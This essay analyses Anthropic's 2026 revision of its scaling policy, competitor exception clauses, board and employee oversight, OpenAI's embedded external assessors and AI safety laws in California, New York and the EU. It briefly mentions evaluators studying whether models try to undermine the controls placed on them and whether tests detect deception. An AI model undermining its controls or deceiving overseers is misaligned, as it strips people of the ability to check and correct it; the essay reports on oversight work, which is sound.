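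Anthropic also found that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, which did not settle the question either. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

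The higher levels of the old policy might also have been impossible for one company to reach. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered a very expensive pause.

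### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and has defended it at length, thinks a safety policy works best when it sets ambitious goals that a company can reach. The old policy did this for jailbreaks. Anthropic had to build better classifiers and get many departments to cooperate on them, which Karnofsky doubts it would have done otherwise. But he saw no way to achieve the required protection against state-backed thieves in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, and he thought the requirement was distorting the company's assessments of risk.

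Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone in 2026 would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them in advance.

This objection to fixed criteria is serious, but it applies mainly to promises as broad as Anthropic's, which covered training as well as deployment and set no limit on how long a pause might last. A company could promise something narrower, such as keeping one finished model from the public until it passes a named test. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for about four weeks and remained a leading developer. A company can therefore delay one model briefly without losing its place at the frontier, although a year's delay might be too long.

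### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change openly instead of quietly breaking the policy later. But he thinks it broke promises people had relied on, and writes that from now on there are "no commitments, only statements of intent". He expects the broken promises to make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another.

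The policy had always allowed for revision, but Anthropic's staff had often described it as much firmer. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, conceded that many employees' early statements, including some of his own, showed "pretty poor judgement". Thomas also said that staff could read early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 as far back as January 2025, which was 13 months before outsiders learned of it.

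Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn. The change looks more like a revision than a waiver, because Anthropic made it before deciding that any model had reached the higher levels. But the new policy took effect immediately, on the same day that Anthropic's staff began to use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely. The company had been discussing the change for so long that it probably did not write the policy for that model, but it could have removed the doubt by applying the new rules only to models whose training had not yet begun.

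Mowshowitz expects the new goals to put less pressure on the company than the old promise did, because public anger enforced that promise and few people will be angry about a missed goal. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports but worried that, without a fixed threshold, the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that causes alarm.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they believe the company lost less than the headlines suggested. If it had kept the promise to pause and then used an exception to avoid pausing, it would have had a reason to play down the risk of its models. They think honesty about the limits was the better choice, although dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

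Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. They suggest it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Neither promise would depend on what competitors do.

### Clauses about competitors

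Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which the company widened in the second version of its policy, in 2024. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since April 2025.

| Policy | What a rival has to do | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Act so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Loosen its own restrictions | An "extreme emergency", for example one in which AI would help with defence |
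| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements | It must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
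| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing | Go ahead without the safeguards it recommends to the industry | It must explain its reasons in a Risk Report |

OpenAI's conditions are fairly demanding as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival sets a low standard if the rival has almost no safeguards. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, which depends on what OpenAI considers a meaningful increase.

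Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival behaved badly. Under the 2026 policy, it begins with looser safeguards and promises to delay a model if the company is clearly ahead with no competitor close behind, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong argument for that model's safety. Both promises apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating research, which Williams and Freund call a very high bar.

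In the second situation, the promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic has five close rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument. The chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival, and it admits it will often lack the information.

Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to adopt. This clause does not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy it.

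### Executives, boards and employees

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and receives reports of violations. A software company would normally divide these jobs between several people. Staff can report a violation to another executive instead, and a board member can receive any report about the officer.

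The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. Anthropic requires both bodies to approve a Risk Report in advance only when the company's case rests largely on the risks other developers' models already pose. The extra check is sensible because a company can easily use its rivals' risks as an excuse. But the officer, who interprets the policy, would probably decide whether the case rests largely on that argument.

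The Trust could not have vetoed the February revision, because the board has to consult it about changes to the policy but only the board has to approve them. But the Trust helps choose the board's members, which gives it some influence over later decisions. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust will use this influence to much effect, given its members and record.

OpenAI's directors have more direct power because their safety committee can halt a release. At both companies, the directors depend on executives and staff to tell them when something is wrong.

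Employees can't block a launch, but they may know about a broken rule before the directors do. Anthropic has to show at least 200 employees the full text of each Risk Report, and its contracts must not stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Employees are a weaker safeguard if speaking up puts their jobs at risk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was retreating from a promise to admit independent evaluators, according to NPR. The firings do not prove that OpenAI was punishing dissent, but they may make other employees more cautious. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of self-regulation.

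### Outside reviewers

The evaluators at issue were the embedded assessors announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. They come from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation agreed its own terms:

- **Apollo Research.** A team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
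- **METR.** It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce.** It will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire.** It will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

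None of the four is known to have a veto over a launch. Their main power is to publish what they find, and OpenAI has some control over that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on its requests for more access and may ask it to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. It isn't taking payment from OpenAI, and it will publish which requests the company refused.

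Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. NPR reports that when employees who are not on an approved list contact the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee who wants to give a quiet warning will probably not contact the assessors.

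Tomek Korbak, one of the three employees OpenAI fired, had been the company's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He called Sam Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening at all, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow them, but agrees they fall short of Altman's pledge.

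Transluce cannot halt a release itself, but it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's board, which can. OpenAI could strengthen this arrangement by promising not to launch a model until the committee has answered any serious objection from an assessor. That would prevent the company from launching a model before reading the assessors' report, without giving the assessors a veto.

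Anthropic's external reviews have a similar problem with timing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board. Outside reviewers receive it up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so the review may appear 37 days after the board gets the report, when a model could already be in use. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board considers a report, and says it may require this in future.

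### What the law requires

A law can require a company to publish its own criteria and follow them, or it can require every company to meet the same standard. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes the first approach. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it uses its assessments to decide whether to release a model. A company that makes a significant change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

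The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law applies in full only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that expects to earn more than the fine from an early launch has little financial reason to wait, though it may care about its reputation.

SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic's February revision, because a company may weaken its framework as long as it explains why. The law also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments. A developer that promises to refuse 95% of a set of dangerous requests can break the law by refusing 94%, but it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to use "appropriate safeguards".

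Companies can also separate their legal duties from their voluntary goals. Anthropic covers its legal obligations in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, and OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal obligations. This lets them set ambitious voluntary goals without risking a fine, but it also means that breaking one may have no legal consequence.

New York came closer to setting a standard. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The ban would have let a court decide that a company's criteria were too weak, even if the company had followed them exactly. But the court would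 have had to decide what counts as unreasonable when experts disagree.

The European Union combines the two approaches. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must define in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, normally using measurable levels of model ability. They may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

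Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it has signed the Code and so still has a duty to stop if the risk is unacceptable. Anthropic makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, but the European Commission can challenge it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although a recall would achieve little once people have downloaded the model's weights. These powers make the Commission the closest thing a frontier lab has to the manager above both sides, at least in Europe.

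The US government has forced a public model offline once, through an export-control order on Claude Fable 5, but the order did not enforce any published release criterion.

Mowshowitz links the weak laws to Anthropic's revision. Karnofsky has argued that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than to impose something new. Mowshowitz replies that, if so, a company that withdraws a commitment also makes it harder for governments to turn that commitment into law.

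### Amodei's proposals

Williams and Freund argued in March 2026 that if competition prevents Anthropic from keeping strict promises, it should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The law would also let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

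The power to block training would give someone outside the company a veto, which neither California's law nor OpenAI's arrangement with its assessors does. A waiting period like the one Westover suggests would be easier to enforce than most release criteria. But it would need a definition of "much stronger", and companies would have a reason to argue that each model was only slightly better than the last.

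David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes rules that serve the companies they are meant to control. Rules can serve large companies by imposing fixed costs. If tests, evaluators and lawyers cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. The largest labs also have the most experience with safety testing, so regulators may copy methods those labs already use.

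A law can exempt small companies, as California's largely does, and Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing them unnecessary work. An exemption doesn't help a challenger that has just grown past the limit. It also doesn't answer open-weight developers, who object that a law requiring every developer to monitor its users and cut off criminals would make it illegal to publish the weights of a powerful model. Companies that sell access to hosted models, such as Anthropic, would then face less competition.

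The waiting period would hurt the leading labs most. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when its weights came out. American labs could keep working with their older models while they waited, but they might still lose much of their lead over Chinese developers, whom an American law would not bind. That risk makes the proposal look less self-interested, but it also gives opponents a different reason to reject it.

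Legislators could reduce the advantage to incumbents by specifying the result they want and leaving the method to the developer. For example, they could require that a model give criminals no significant help with biological weapons, even after skilled testers have tried to remove its safeguards. A hosted model could pass because of its classifiers and monitoring, and an open-weight model could if it lacked the dangerous ability and the testers could not restore it by retraining.
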